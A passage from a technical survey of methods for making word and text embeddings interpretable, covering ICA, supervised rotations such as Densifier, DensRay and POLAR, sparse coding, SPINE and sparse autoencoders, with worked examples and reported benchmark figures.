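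Some independent components don't correspond to a topic. One would be better named "frequency" than "grammatical words". Its top words are "s, and, was, in, by", but its values rise with word frequency across the vocabulary.

### The names depend on the model and the data

In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) applied ICA to vectors from 25 models that turn whole texts into vectors. They tested the models on pairs of texts, such as sentences and their translations. For each model and data set, they reduced the vectors to 32 independent components and picked the one on which the two texts of a pair differed most. To name this component, they embedded the 10,000 most common words of the language and looked at which had the highest and lowest values on it.

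For English and Finnish sentences, the words at one end were about Finnish and translation. For school science questions and their answers, one end had animals, shapes and units, which are typical answers. But news articles with their summaries, and statements with contradictory ones, produced no clear group of words. Myntti and colleagues concede that the quality of the explanations is "heavily model and dataset-dependent".

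The amount of data may explain part of this. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that a search for unusual directions can find apparent structure by chance unless the data has far fewer columns than rows. They consider this unlikely for their multilingual vectors, which have 300 columns and 50,000 words per language. The two data sets without clear words had only 80 and 90 pairs, or at most 180 vectors for 32 components, while the translation data had up to 5,000 pairs. Data size can't explain why the words also varied between models on the same texts.

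## Can a dimension be made to carry a chosen concept?

Varimax and ICA choose axes from the shape of the data, and people name the axes afterwards, so someone who wants an axis for favourable versus unfavourable words may not get one. In supervised rotation, the user first labels some words according to the chosen concept. A program then searches for an orthogonal matrix Q that puts the difference between the labels into a column reserved for it.

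### Densifier

The first method of this kind was Densifier, by Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*. Each training word has the label +1 or −1, for positive or negative, concrete or abstract, frequent or rare. Let q be the column of Q reserved for the concept, so that a word with the vector w gets the value wq. Densifier maximises

α Σ |(u − v)q| − (1 − α) Σ |(u − v)q|

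The first sum covers pairs of words with different labels, which should end up far apart on the axis. The second covers pairs with the same label, which should end up close together. The weight α sets the balance between the two sums.

In the earlier example, suppose the countries italy (3, 3) and france (4, 4) have the label +1, and the job titles minister (3, −3) and chairman (4, −4) have the label −1. On the axis (0, 1), words with different labels are 7 apart on average and words with the same label are 1 apart. On the axis (0.71, 0.71), which the 45-degree rotation gave to the countries, those averages are 4.95 and 0.71. With α = ½ and averages in place of sums, Densifier scores (0, 1) higher. This axis puts countries at one end and job titles at the other, whereas simple structure would give each group its own axis.

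Densifier finds Q by stochastic gradient descent. Each step leaves Q slightly non-orthogonal, so the program replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix, as gradient projection does for varimax. Rothe and colleagues start with steps so large that Q changes almost at random, and make each step 1% smaller than the last. At some point the objective improves steeply within about 50 steps. Training took less than five minutes.

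The method scores every word in the vocabulary, including words nobody labelled. For vectors trained on Twitter, the ten most positive words included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the training labels contained no hashtags. About 300 labelled words were enough for good results.

### DensRay

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, replaced the absolute differences with their squares, which makes the training unnecessary. For a difference vector d = u − v, written as a row,

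(dq)² = q'd'dq

The vector q is the same for all pairs, so one can add up the matrices d'd first. With weights a and b for the two kinds of pairs, the objective becomes q'Aq, where

A = a Σ d'd (different labels) − b Σ d'd (same label)

The matrix A is symmetric, so the unit-length q that maximises q'Aq is its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A standard routine computes it directly, with no step size to tune. Dufter and Schütze call this method DensRay.

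If both labels have the same number of words and a and b are equal, the scatter of the words within each group cancels out, and A is proportional to m'm, where m is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. DensRay's axis then runs in the direction from one average to the other. In the example, the countries average (3.5, 3.5) and the job titles (3.5, −3.5), so m = (0, 7) and q = (0, 1)'. All other eigenvalues are zero, so A does not determine a second axis for the same concept. If the groups differ in size, the scatter does not cancel and also influences the axis.

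### Predicting the labels of new words

To compare the two methods, Dufter and Schütze trained them on part of a word list and used them to predict the scores of the remaining words. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for a random order and rises as more pairs are in the right order. If the true labels have only two values, a perfect ranking scores at most about 0.71 in the usual version of τ. They also tested a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to that boundary can serve as an axis.

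| Concept and vectors | Densifier | DensRay | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English news | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| Sentiment, Czech web | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.585 |
| Sentiment, French web | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.565 |
| Concreteness, English news | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Mean of eight tests | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.618 |

Densifier and DensRay perform about equally well, but DensRay is more reliable. When Dufter and Schütze repeated the concreteness test with 40 random samples of training words, Densifier's score sometimes dropped sharply. The drops disappeared when they removed Densifier's step for restoring orthogonality.

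The SVM did better than both, possibly because the line between two averages ignores how widely the words scatter in each direction, while an SVM adjusts its boundary to the words near it. The SVM's axis can also be a column of an orthogonal matrix, since the other columns can be any directions perpendicular to it and to each other. Finding a good axis for a single concept therefore doesn't require the special objective of Densifier and DensRay.

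Frequency was harder to capture than sentiment or concreteness. Rothe and colleagues got a τ of 0.361 for frequency in English, compared with 0.622 for sentiment and 0.623 for concreteness. They suggest that rare words can occur in the same contexts as frequent ones, so the vectors contain little information about frequency. But the test was also harder, because the labels separated the 2,000 most frequent words from words around rank 21,000, while the test words all came from the top 5,000.

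An axis can score well and still carry more than the intended concept. On the concreteness axis, the top words at one end were "tree, truck, kitchen, dog, bike" and at the other "fundamental, obvious, legitimate, reasonable, optimistic". The concrete words are nouns and the abstract ones are adjectives, so the axis may also encode part of speech. A label list with the same mix of nouns and adjectives in both groups would help separate concreteness from part of speech.

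### Keeping or deleting the chosen columns

Rothe and colleagues call the reserved columns an ultradense subspace because a few of them contain most of the vectors' information about the concept. They used such columns to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. A neural network was right 66.6% of the time with all 400 dimensions, 66.2% with 40 chosen by Densifier, and 64.6% with four. Training was 21 times faster with 40 dimensions and 44 times faster with four. For Czech film reviews, accuracy was 80.3% with either 400 or 40 dimensions and 77.1% with four. These figures may understate the accuracy lost by using fewer dimensions, because the network also received scores from sentiment word lists as separate inputs.

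Training vectors with fewer dimensions works less well than extracting one dimension from larger vectors. Twitter vectors trained with 60 dimensions gave a τ of 0.568 for sentiment, compared with 0.661 for one dimension extracted from 400. Apparently word2vec needs many dimensions to capture information about sentiment, even though a rotation can later concentrate most of it in one.

Multiplying by the orthogonal matrix loses no information, but keeping only four of the 400 columns discards the information in the rest. Those four may be enough for sentiment but useless for telling countries from job titles.

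One can also delete the chosen column. In the four-word example, deleting the values on (0, 1) leaves italy and minister both at 3, so they become identical. Dufter and Schütze deleted a gender axis and compared the vectors of occupations with those of "man" and "woman". Before the deletion, "actress" had the largest gap towards "woman", with a cosine of 0.46 with "woman" and 0.23 with "man". "Maestro" had the largest gap towards "man", with 0.30 for "man" and 0.12 for "woman". Afterwards, the largest gaps were about half as big, 0.11 towards "woman" and 0.08 towards "man".

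So some gender information remained. The occupations that now leaned most towards "woman" were lawyer, ambassador, attorney, legislator and minister. Removing the direction that separates two group averages makes the averages coincide, but individual words can still differ in other columns. Dufter and Schütze presented the experiment as qualitative and did not test whether a classifier could still recover gender from the remaining columns.

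Deleting an axis can also remove useful information. Another experiment solved analogies using an axis that separates the two sides of a relation, such as countries and capitals. The method looks for words that lie far along the axis and are similar to the given word. Deleting the axis before computing the similarity lowered average precision on one collection of analogies from 0.60 to 0.53 for fastText vectors, but left it at 0.48 for word2vec vectors.

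### Concepts that overlap

An orthogonal matrix has perpendicular columns, so it can give every concept its best axis only if the concepts' best directions are also perpendicular, which they may not be. Rothe and colleagues assume that sentiment, concreteness and frequency do not correlate, but concede that other properties might. Suppose the best directions for two concepts have a cosine of 0.6. If one axis follows the first concept's best direction, every other axis must be perpendicular to it, so the second concept's axis can have a cosine of at most √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 with its own best direction.

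Densifier can find axes for several concepts at once and spread this loss among them. DensRay has to find them one at a time, so the first concept gets its ideal axis and the later ones have to fit into the remaining space. The result therefore depends on the order, and in a long list of related concepts, the last ones may get axes that hardly match their labels.

### Giving up right angles

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* describes a method that gives each of 110 concepts its own column without requiring the columns to be at right angles. The concepts come from SEMCAT, a collection of 6,559 words sorted into categories such as metals, jobs and cooking. For each category and each of 300 GloVe dimensions, the method computes a weight. The weight is large in magnitude if the category's words differ from all other words in their average or spread, and negative if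 their average is lower. A word's score for a category is the weighted sum of its standardised values on the 300 dimensions.

Using spread to set the weights can mislead. In dimension 133, words about cars average −0.08 and the whole vocabulary averages −0.04, but the car words vary much less. The paper's formula gives a weight with a magnitude of about 0.16, nearly all of it from the difference in spread. The weight is negative because the car average is slightly lower, so words with the lowest values in dimension 133 gain most on the car axis, even though the car words lie near the middle.

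The new columns had an interpretability score of 71.3, compared with 12.0 for GloVe and 5.1 for random numbers. But the score counts how many top words belong to a SEMCAT category, and the same categories were used to define the columns. A fairer test computed the weights from 60% of each category's words and measured how many of the remaining 40% appeared among the top words. On this test, the weights did better than each category's average vector. Reducing 300 columns to 110 also discards at least 190 independent directions, which can't be recovered from the new columns.

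Projecting word vectors onto chosen concepts can badly distort the distances between words, even when there are as many concepts as dimensions. Şenel and colleagues took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, averaged the vectors in each group and projected all words onto these averages. Accuracy on semantic analogies fell from 79% to 12%, and the average correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.55 to 0.25.

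One method builds the concepts into the training of GloVe. It assigns one group of thesaurus words to each column and adds a penalty for every word in the group whose value x in that column is too small. The penalty is proportional to ½e⁻²ˣ for x below 0.5 and falls more slowly above that. It acts directly on only about 33,000 of the 90 million numbers in the embedding table. Related words outside the group also get high values in the column, because GloVe gives similar vectors to words with similar contexts. For example, "guerrilla", "insurgency" and "mujahideen" reached the top of the warfare column without being in its thesaurus group.

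This version scored about as high for interpretability as the projections (65 for both), but it kept its accuracy on semantic analogies (80%) and raised the similarity correlation to 0.58. This is probably because GloVe's objective, like word2vec's, leaves the columns largely undetermined, so a small penalty can select a readable solution from many equally good ones. However, this version requires retraining the vectors on the full text, and a stronger penalty lowered accuracy on syntactic analogies.

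Some columns still had unrelated words among their top words. Those for taste included "polish", "warsaw", "kraków" and "katarzyna", presumably because the text did not distinguish "polish" meaning refinement from the nationality. The choice of groups was also partly arbitrary. The thesaurus yielded 566, and Şenel and colleagues dropped 266, mostly the smallest, to match the number of columns.

### Axes from pairs of opposites

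Psychologists have long measured attitudes by asking people to place a word on scales such as cold to hot or soft to hard. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) builds such scales from word vectors. Each axis is the difference between the vectors of two opposites, such as hot minus cold. This is the same as DensRay's line between two group averages when each group contains only one word, so POLAR needs few labels but depends heavily on the two words chosen.

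Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs for 300-dimensional vectors. If the differences are the rows of a matrix D, POLAR looks for coordinates e with eD = w, so that a weighted sum of the differences rebuilds the word vector w. With more pairs than dimensions there are many solutions, and POLAR takes the shortest:

e = w(D'D)⁻¹D'

No information is lost, because eD = w. But the dot product of two words changes from wv' to w(D'D)⁻¹v', so cosines generally change. A word's value on the cold-to-hot scale also depends on every other pair in the list, because all the pairs enter D'D. Adding a pair about taste can therefore change a word's value on that scale.

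With fewer than 300 pairs, the axes can't represent every direction, so some information is lost. When the number of pairs is close to 300, the calculation becomes numerically unstable, and Mathew and colleagues left this range out of their plots.

The changed cosines improved scores on some tests and worsened them on others. With GloVe, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.455 on SimLex-999. With word2vec, the correlation fell from 0.635 to 0.554 on a test of related words. Analogy accuracy fell from 74.0% to 70.4% for word2vec and from 75.1% to 72.7% for GloVe.

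Mathew and colleagues also asked people whether the scales fit the words. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw ten scales and picked the five that described it best. Five of the ten were the scales on which the word had its largest values in POLAR, and the other five were drawn at random from the lower half of the ranking. The scale that annotators chose most often was among POLAR's five in 87.6% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Their top two scales were both among POLAR's five in 66.7% of cases, compared with 22% by chance. All five scales matched in only 8.6% of cases, though the annotators also disagreed with each other beyond two or three scales.

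This is an easy test, because the wrong answers came from scales that hardly applied to the word. Some matches are also trivial, such as the top scales for "apple" (apple to orange) and "run" (run to stop). Other scales have understandable words at each end but no clear meaning, such as "fix" to "science", which ranks second for "phone". Naming an axis after two words does not ensure that the values between them form a sensible scale.

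### Significance after a rotation

One can test an axis statistically by holding back some labelled words and checking whether the axis predicts their labels. This is harder when one extracts several axes and then rotates them to make them readable. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) examine this case for partial least squares (PLS) in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*.

PLS finds the direction along which the word vectors have the highest covariance with an outcome, such as ratings of how pleasant each word is. If the outcome is one of two labels, each given to the same number of words, this direction is again the line between the two groups' averages. PLS then removes what this component explains and finds the next one in the remainder. The components come in a fixed order, but their top words may be hard to interpret, so Lenartowicz and Plisiecki rotate the components with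 varimax.

Each component has a weight for predicting the outcome. Refitting these weights after a rotation cancels the rotation's effect, just as adjusting a network's first layer does. Any rotation, even a random one, therefore gives the same predictions for the held-back words as varimax, and the same significance for the components as a group.

Rotation can, however, change the weight on a single axis. Suppose the outcome depends only on the first of two components, with weights (2, 0). After a 45-degree rotation the weights are (1.41, 1.41), up to their signs, so both axes now seem to matter. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki test single components, but only in their original order. Each test checks whether a component adds to the ones before it, and the sequence stops at the first failure. A varimax axis mixes several components, so it has no place in this order and is tested only as part of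 the group.

Significance wouldn't prove that an axis has the right name, either. In one simulation, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki planted a second direction that affected the outcome only indirectly. The second varimax axis had a cosine of at most 0.29 with the planted direction, but the axis correlated with the outcome and the test found a signal in 80% to 100% of runs. A component can also be significant without mattering much. For English pleasantness ratings, the third component had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴ but raised the explained variance only from 60.1% to 61.9%.

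They also applied the method to ratings of pleasantness, arousal and dominance for English and Polish words, and of the first two for Spanish. In all eight cases, three components together predicted the ratings significantly, and the first rotated axis matched the usual emotional scale. Another axis in each case had technical words at one end and emotional words at the other, such as "industrial, containing, metal" and "blessings, faithful, compassion" in English. This axis is less likely to be an accident because it appeared in all three languages, but its interpretation remains a separate hypothesis.

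The axis names also depend on which words the varimax criterion covers. It can be restricted to a hand-picked list of content words, which makes the axes easier to read but lets a researcher try several lists until the axes look right. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, whose method includes this option, recommend choosing the list in advance and reporting the axes for the whole vocabulary as well.

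## What do sparse codes gain over a rotation, and what do they lose?

Rotating 300-dimensional vectors gives 300 axes, or 600 directions if both ends of every axis have a meaning, but English has far more topics and word senses. For example, the twelve months lie on a circle in Karkada and colleagues' vectors. The circle's plane has room for only two perpendicular axes, so no rotation can give each month its own axis.

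Sparse coding does not require its axes to be at right angles, so it can have more axes than the space has dimensions. These axes are called atoms, and together they form a dictionary, which is overcomplete if it has more atoms than dimensions. With twelve atoms in the plane, one pointing at each month, every month has a code with a single non-zero weight.

According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks encode more features than they have dimensions, which works because only a few features are active at a time. If the hypothesis is right, a single coordinate will usually mix several features, and rotating to a new set of 300 axes cannot separate them all. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) presents sparse coding as a way to recover these features.

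### The objective

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, start from finished word vectors and look for a dictionary D and a code a for each word w that minimise

Σ (‖w − aD‖² + λ‖a‖₁) + τ‖D‖²

The sum runs over all words. Each row of D is an atom, so aD is the rebuilt vector, and the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is an L1 penalty on the weights in the code, and the third is the sum of the squared entries of the dictionary. Without the third term, doubling every atom and halving every weight would leave aD unchanged and halve the L1 penalty, so rescaling could shrink that penalty towards zero without making the codes any sparser. Faruqui and colleagues set its coefficient τ to 10⁻⁵, which kept the atoms close to length 1.

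The months show how the L1 penalty works. Suppose January is at (1, 0), February is 30 degrees further round at (0.87, 0.5), and λ is 0.2. If the dictionary has an atom pointing at February, the best weight for it is 0.9. The error is then 0.01 and the penalty 0.18, for a total of 0.19. With only the two perpendicular axes, the best weights are 0.77 and 0.40 and the total is 0.25, so the code with one active atom has the lower total.

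The best weight is 0.9 rather than 1 because a slightly smaller weight reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. An L1 penalty therefore makes rebuilt vectors too short, even when the dictionary contains exactly the right atom.

For a real GloVe vector with 300 dimensions, Faruqui and colleagues use 3,000 atoms of 300 numbers each. The program goes through these steps:

1. Multiply the current code by D and subtract the result from the word vector.
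2. For each of the 3,000 weights, compute how fast the error would change if the weight changed, and average this rate over the rounds so far.
3. Set the weight to zero if the average rate is no larger than λ. Otherwise, adjust it.
4. Adjust the atoms to reduce the error, and repeat.

In the final code, 91% of the entries are zero, but the vectors are so much longer that an average word still has about 270 non-zero weights, almost as many as the 300 numbers it started with. However, each column is now non-zero for only about 9% of the words, so it can represent just that group of words.

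The number of non-zero weights also varies widely between words. Faruqui and colleagues turned a set of 50-dimensional vectors into codes with 500 columns and 98% zeros, or ten non-zero weights per word on average. Yet three animal names all had non-zero weights in the same 102 columns.

### What non-negative weights add

*Word Equations* (2020) uses words and grammatical features as atoms, so the codes can be read directly. The code for "carbon" begins with 0.79 nitrogen − 0.38 capitalization + 0.3 fossil, and its smaller terms include wood, atoms, aluminum and greenhouse. These terms reflect both the chemical element and the greenhouse gas. Other terms are harder to explain, such as −0.025 demon and −0.0041 witches in the code for "reefs".

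Negative weights describe a word by what it is not. *SPINE* argues against them by citing studies in which people described things by listing a few positive properties. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty. Non-negative weights also prevent atoms from cancelling each other in the weighted sum through weights of opposite sign, and only the high end of each column needs a name.

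Faruqui and colleagues tested a version with non-negative codes. Their formula also requires non-negative atoms, but they write that the constraint applies only to the codes. The written description must be right, because non-negative codes and atoms together cannot reproduce the negative entries of ordinary word vectors.

Requiring non-negative weights may not change the codes much in some cases. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, allowed negative weights, but most weights still came out non-negative. They suggest this is because a word's appearance is better explained by the topics being discussed than by the topics not being discussed.

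### From word counts to finished vectors

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell had already combined sparsity and non-negativity in 2012. Their method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), factors a table of word co-occurrence statistics directly, so it doesn't need finished word vectors. Şenel and colleagues note that the program must keep the whole table in memory, which limits its scale. Murphy and colleagues also applied the word intrusion test to word vectors, and later papers adopted their rule for choosing intruders.

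Faruqui and colleagues avoided the memory problem by starting from existing vectors. They expanded four kinds of vectors, with 48 to 300 dimensions, into codes with 500 to 3,000. Scores rose by an average of 4.2 points across seven tasks. When they replaced every positive weight in the non-negative codes with 1, the gain was 4.8 points, so performance on these tasks depended mainly on which atoms a word used.

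Six of the seven tasks were text classification with a linear classifier, and a longer code helps such a classifier for a reason unrelated to readability. The code is a non-linear function of the original vector, so a flat boundary in 3,000 dimensions can correspond to a curved one in the original 300. Consistent with this, the 50- and 48-dimensional vectors gained 5.3 and 6.7 points, while the two 300-dimensional ones gained 3.2 and 1.4. When Faruqui and colleagues classified questions by type, sparse codes raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.2% for skip-gram vectors. Park and colleagues used classifiers that can learn curved boundaries, and sparse codes lowered their accuracy on the same kind of task from 92.0% to 91.0%.

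### Atoms as word senses

Arora and colleagues use sparse coding to find the different senses of a word. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but it has only one vector. They argue that this vector is approximately an average of the vectors each sense would have if it were a separate word, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" are about clothing, the clothing vector has a weight of 0.75.

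To test this, they created artificial words with two meanings by replacing both words in each of many unrelated pairs with a single new token throughout Wikipedia. They then trained a vector for each token. With 1,000 pairs, the new tokens' GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted weighted average. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still 0.77.

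For real words, they built sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The average cosine between a word's vector and the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the type of vector. Three random sense vectors in 300 dimensions would give about 0.1.

There are infinitely many ways to split a vector into a sum, so the vector for "tie" alone doesn't determine its senses. Requiring many words to share the same directions, which Arora and colleagues call discourse atoms, narrows the options. An atom near "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat" can then also account for the clothing sense of "tie".

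Each word can use at most five atoms, and there is no L1 penalty to shrink the weights. The k-SVD algorithm alternates between choosing atoms for each word and adjusting the atoms to fit the words that use them. This would be ordinary clustering if each word could use only one atom, but allowing five lets the clusters overlap.

About 2,000 atoms worked best for vectors with 300 dimensions. The five for "spring" have these nearest words:

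- beginning, until, months
- dampers, brakes, suspension
- flower, flowers, flowering
- creek, brook, river
- humid, winters, summers

The last atom or two in a word's sparse code are often mistakes, according to Arora and colleagues. The atoms for "tie" include clothing, football results and electrical wires, but the fifth is about opera singers. Allowing more atoms per word makes this worse. The squared weights add up to roughly the squared length of the vector, so the weights tend to shrink as atoms are added, and small contributions are hard to tell from noise. Five equal weights would each be 45% of the vector's length, while thirty would each be 18%.

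In another test, a program received a word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were right, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. When the program used NNSE vectors instead of Arora and colleagues' own, the share of its choices that were right was 25% lower, and the share of true senses it found was 28% lower.

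But 2,000 atoms are too few for all the senses in English, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, so their program also had to use the word's full vector to score the candidates. They also excluded about 100 atoms that looked meaningless because they appeared in the codes of very many words or had no word near them.

A rotation can separate senses too if someone supplies labels. *Explaining Word Embeddings via Disentangled Representation* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2020) rotates GloVe vectors so that each of five attributes, such as animal or location, has its own block of dimensions. In the animal block, the words nearest to "turkey" are "geese", "flock" and "goose", and in the location block they are "greece", "cyprus" and "ankara". So the original 300 dimensions contain both senses, and extracting them doesn't require extra atoms.

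The separation is incomplete, however. A classifier could tell places from other words with 83.8% accuracy using the location block, but it also reached 67.5% to 72.5% using the other blocks, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity and analogy scores changed slightly. An exactly orthogonal matrix would have preserved them, so the rotation must have been approximate. The blocks also have only 300 dimensions between them, so this method could not give each of 2,000 topics its own column.

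### SPINE and how a sparse autoencoder works

In sparse coding, a program has to search for the best code for every word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a function that computes the code in one step. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual design. An encoder turns a vector h into a longer code z without negative entries, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original vector. Training minimises

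‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is nearly the same objective as before, with the decoder's matrix serving as the dictionary. But the encoder is usually one matrix multiplication and a simple threshold function, so its codes may be worse than those from a full search.

*SPINE* applies this idea to word vectors, with 300 inputs and 1,000 code entries. The encoder multiplies the word vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The decoder multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds another set of constants.

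*SPINE* replaces the L1 penalty with two others. The first applies when a column's average over all words is above 0.15. A column could avoid this penalty without containing any zeros, by having the value 0.15 for every word, so the second penalty is z(1 − z) for each entry z. This is 0.25 for an entry of 0.5 and zero for an entry of 0 or 1. Even if all entries were exactly 0 or 1, an average word could still have up to 150 active columns.

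*SPINE* uses this design because an L1 penalty doesn't control how the zeros are distributed across columns. The penalty is the same whether one column is zero for all words or two columns are each zero for half of them. In the paper's experiments, an L1 penalty strong enough to make the columns coherent also caused a large reconstruction error.

In the word intrusion test, the majority of annotators found the intruder in 68% of questions for codes based on GloVe and in 75% for codes based on word2vec. For the original vectors, the figures were 23% and 26%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

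The columns also separate some word senses. "Remote" has a high value in one column alongside "villages" and "huts", and in another alongside "button", "click" and "keyboard".

### Sparse codes for whole texts

Recent work applies SAEs to models that turn a whole sentence or document into a vector. Many search systems return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's, but it is hard to see why a document came up. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* trains SAEs on the vectors of one such model, SimLM, to explain both the vectors and its search results.

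A sparse code for a document resembles a list of keywords, with atoms in place of words. *Latent Terms* reports that these atoms are easy to extract from these search models. Like words, the atoms follow Zipf's law, meaning that a few are very common and most are rare. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by their keywords, can therefore use them, which is a practical benefit even if people cannot name the atoms.

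*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents SAE codes as a toolkit for data analysis, and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to match such codes to human concepts. *ISBC* (2026) makes sparse binary codes from existing text embeddings, as Faruqui and colleagues did for words in 2015.

### Why do the interpretability tests disagree?

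Faruqui and colleagues' codes did better than the original vectors when people judged them, but worse on Park and colleagues' distance ratio:

| Test | Original vectors | Faruqui's codes | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Faruqui and colleagues | 57% | 71% | – |
| People, in *SPINE*, from GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| People, in *SPINE*, from word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Distance ratio, from skip-gram | 1.258 | 1.089 | – |
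| Distance ratio, from GloVe | 1.095 | 1.050 | – |

(Faruqui and colleagues' text describes the rise from 57% to 71% as a rise in agreement between annotators, but their table shows that these figures are accuracies.)

The two human tests differ mainly in how they chose columns. Faruqui and colleagues took the 25 columns with the highest variance from each of their four sets of vectors. In the codes with 3,000 columns, those 25 are less than 1% of the columns and probably among the most readable. *SPINE* drew 300 columns at random from each code. This difference may explain most of the gap between 71% and the later 28% and 42%.

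With 300 questions, the rise from 23% to 28% for GloVe could be due to chance, but the rise from 26% to 42% for word2vec is too large for that. Faruqui's codes therefore seem to make word2vec columns somewhat more readable on average, though far less than the first test suggested.

The comparison between *SPINE* and Faruqui's method is slightly uneven. *SPINE* chose its own settings for high topic coherence, an automatic measure of readability. It ran Faruqui's method with 1,000 columns instead of 3,000 and otherwise used the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen to match human similarity ratings well. Some of *SPINE*'s lead may come from this difference in tuning.

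The number of columns in Park and colleagues' codes explains little of why their ratios are low. The ratio tends to fall as dense vectors gain columns, but zeros add nothing to a vector's length, so for sparse codes the number of active columns matters more than the total. If Park and colleagues' skip-gram codes had 92% zeros, as Faruqui and colleagues' did, a word would have about 240 active columns. Random codes of this kind would have a ratio of about 1.06, not far below the 1.08 for random vectors with 300 dense columns.

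A more likely reason is that sparse coding changes the distances that the ratio uses. In the months example, the cosine between January and February is 0.87 in the original plane but 0 in the codes, because each month has its own atom. Top words that are obviously related can therefore be far apart in the code. One could avoid this by taking the top words from the code but measuring their distances in the original vectors.

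*SPINE* also used a smaller vocabulary of 17,000 common words, while Park and colleagues used 306,491 words, most of them rare. Rare words have less reliable vectors and can make a column look incoherent if they reach the top of it.

None of these experiments asked people to judge rotated vectors and sparse codes in the same test. Park and colleagues ranked rotation above sparse coding using an automatic score that may be biased against sparse codes. *SPINE* did well with human judges, but that does not show that its columns are more readable than those of a good rotation.

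### What the codes lose

Unlike an orthogonal rotation, a sparse code usually changes the dot products between words, and one cannot undo it exactly. Park and colleagues' results for skip-gram vectors show the effect on several tasks:

| Task | Original | Sparse code | Non-negative sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (rank correlation) | 0.374 | 0.390 | 0.384 |
| Semantic analogies | 0.668 | 0.640 | 0.566 |
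| Syntactic analogies | 0.652 | 0.594 | 0.480 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.741 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Grouping of three-word phrases | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

Sparse coding lowers analogy scores the most. To solve an analogy, a program adds and subtracts vectors, as in king − man + woman. But the code of a sum is generally not the sum of the codes, and subtracting non-negative codes can produce negative entries, which no word's code has. The other scores rose slightly, so the changed distances don't hurt every use. *SPINE* lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.668 to 0.648 for GloVe and from 0.684 to 0.628 for word2vec.

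The reconstruction error is partly a choice. *SPINE* found that settings with more coherent columns had larger errors, so it capped the error and used the most coherent version below that limit. Using 2,000 or more columns made them easier to interpret, but performance on other tasks fell severely. In the extreme case of one column per word, each word's code would have a single 1, so every column would be perfectly readable but the codes would contain no information about how words are related.

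Someone also has to name 3,000 columns instead of 300, and a topic may be spread over several of them. The codes hardly save space, since a program has to store about 240 to 270 weights for each word, the position of each weight, and a dictionary of 900,000 numbers.

Finally, the atoms depend on choices that a rotation doesn't require. Faruqui and colleagues tried three values of λ and two dictionary sizes, and Arora and colleagues picked 2,000 atoms after running their program repeatedly from random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms from one run, but not all, had a close counterpart in another.

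### When is a dictionary unique?

Reordering the atoms, or doubling an atom and halving its weights, makes no real difference to a dictionary. Mathematicians call a dictionary unique if the data allow no other changes. A dictionary for dense codes is never unique, because changing the dictionary can cancel any invertible mixing of the code's columns, just as changing C can cancel a mixing of W's columns in word2vec. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because mixing the columns of a sparse code usually turns many of its zeros into nonzero values.

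First, each word must have only one sparse code for a given dictionary. This depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that codes with at most m non-zero weights are unique if the spark is greater than 2m. If a vector had two such codes, their difference would put non-zero weights on at most 2m atoms and produce the zero vector. Those atoms would then be linearly dependent, which a spark greater than 2m rules out.

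The twelve months fail this test. The atoms for January and July point in opposite directions, so they are linearly dependent and the spark is 2. January's code could be 1 on its own atom or −1 on July's. Requiring non-negative weights removes this ambiguity, and the L1 penalty removes others. For example, February lies half-way between January and March, so their atoms can rebuild it, but their weights add up to 1.15, while February's own atom needs a weight of 1.

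Any 301 vectors in a 300-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 301 and the theorem can cover only codes with at most 150 non-zero weights. Faruqui and colleagues' codes for GloVe average about 270, well above this limit. Arora and colleagues use five atoms per word, so the theorem applies to their codes if every set of ten atoms is linearly independent, which is plausible for 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions.

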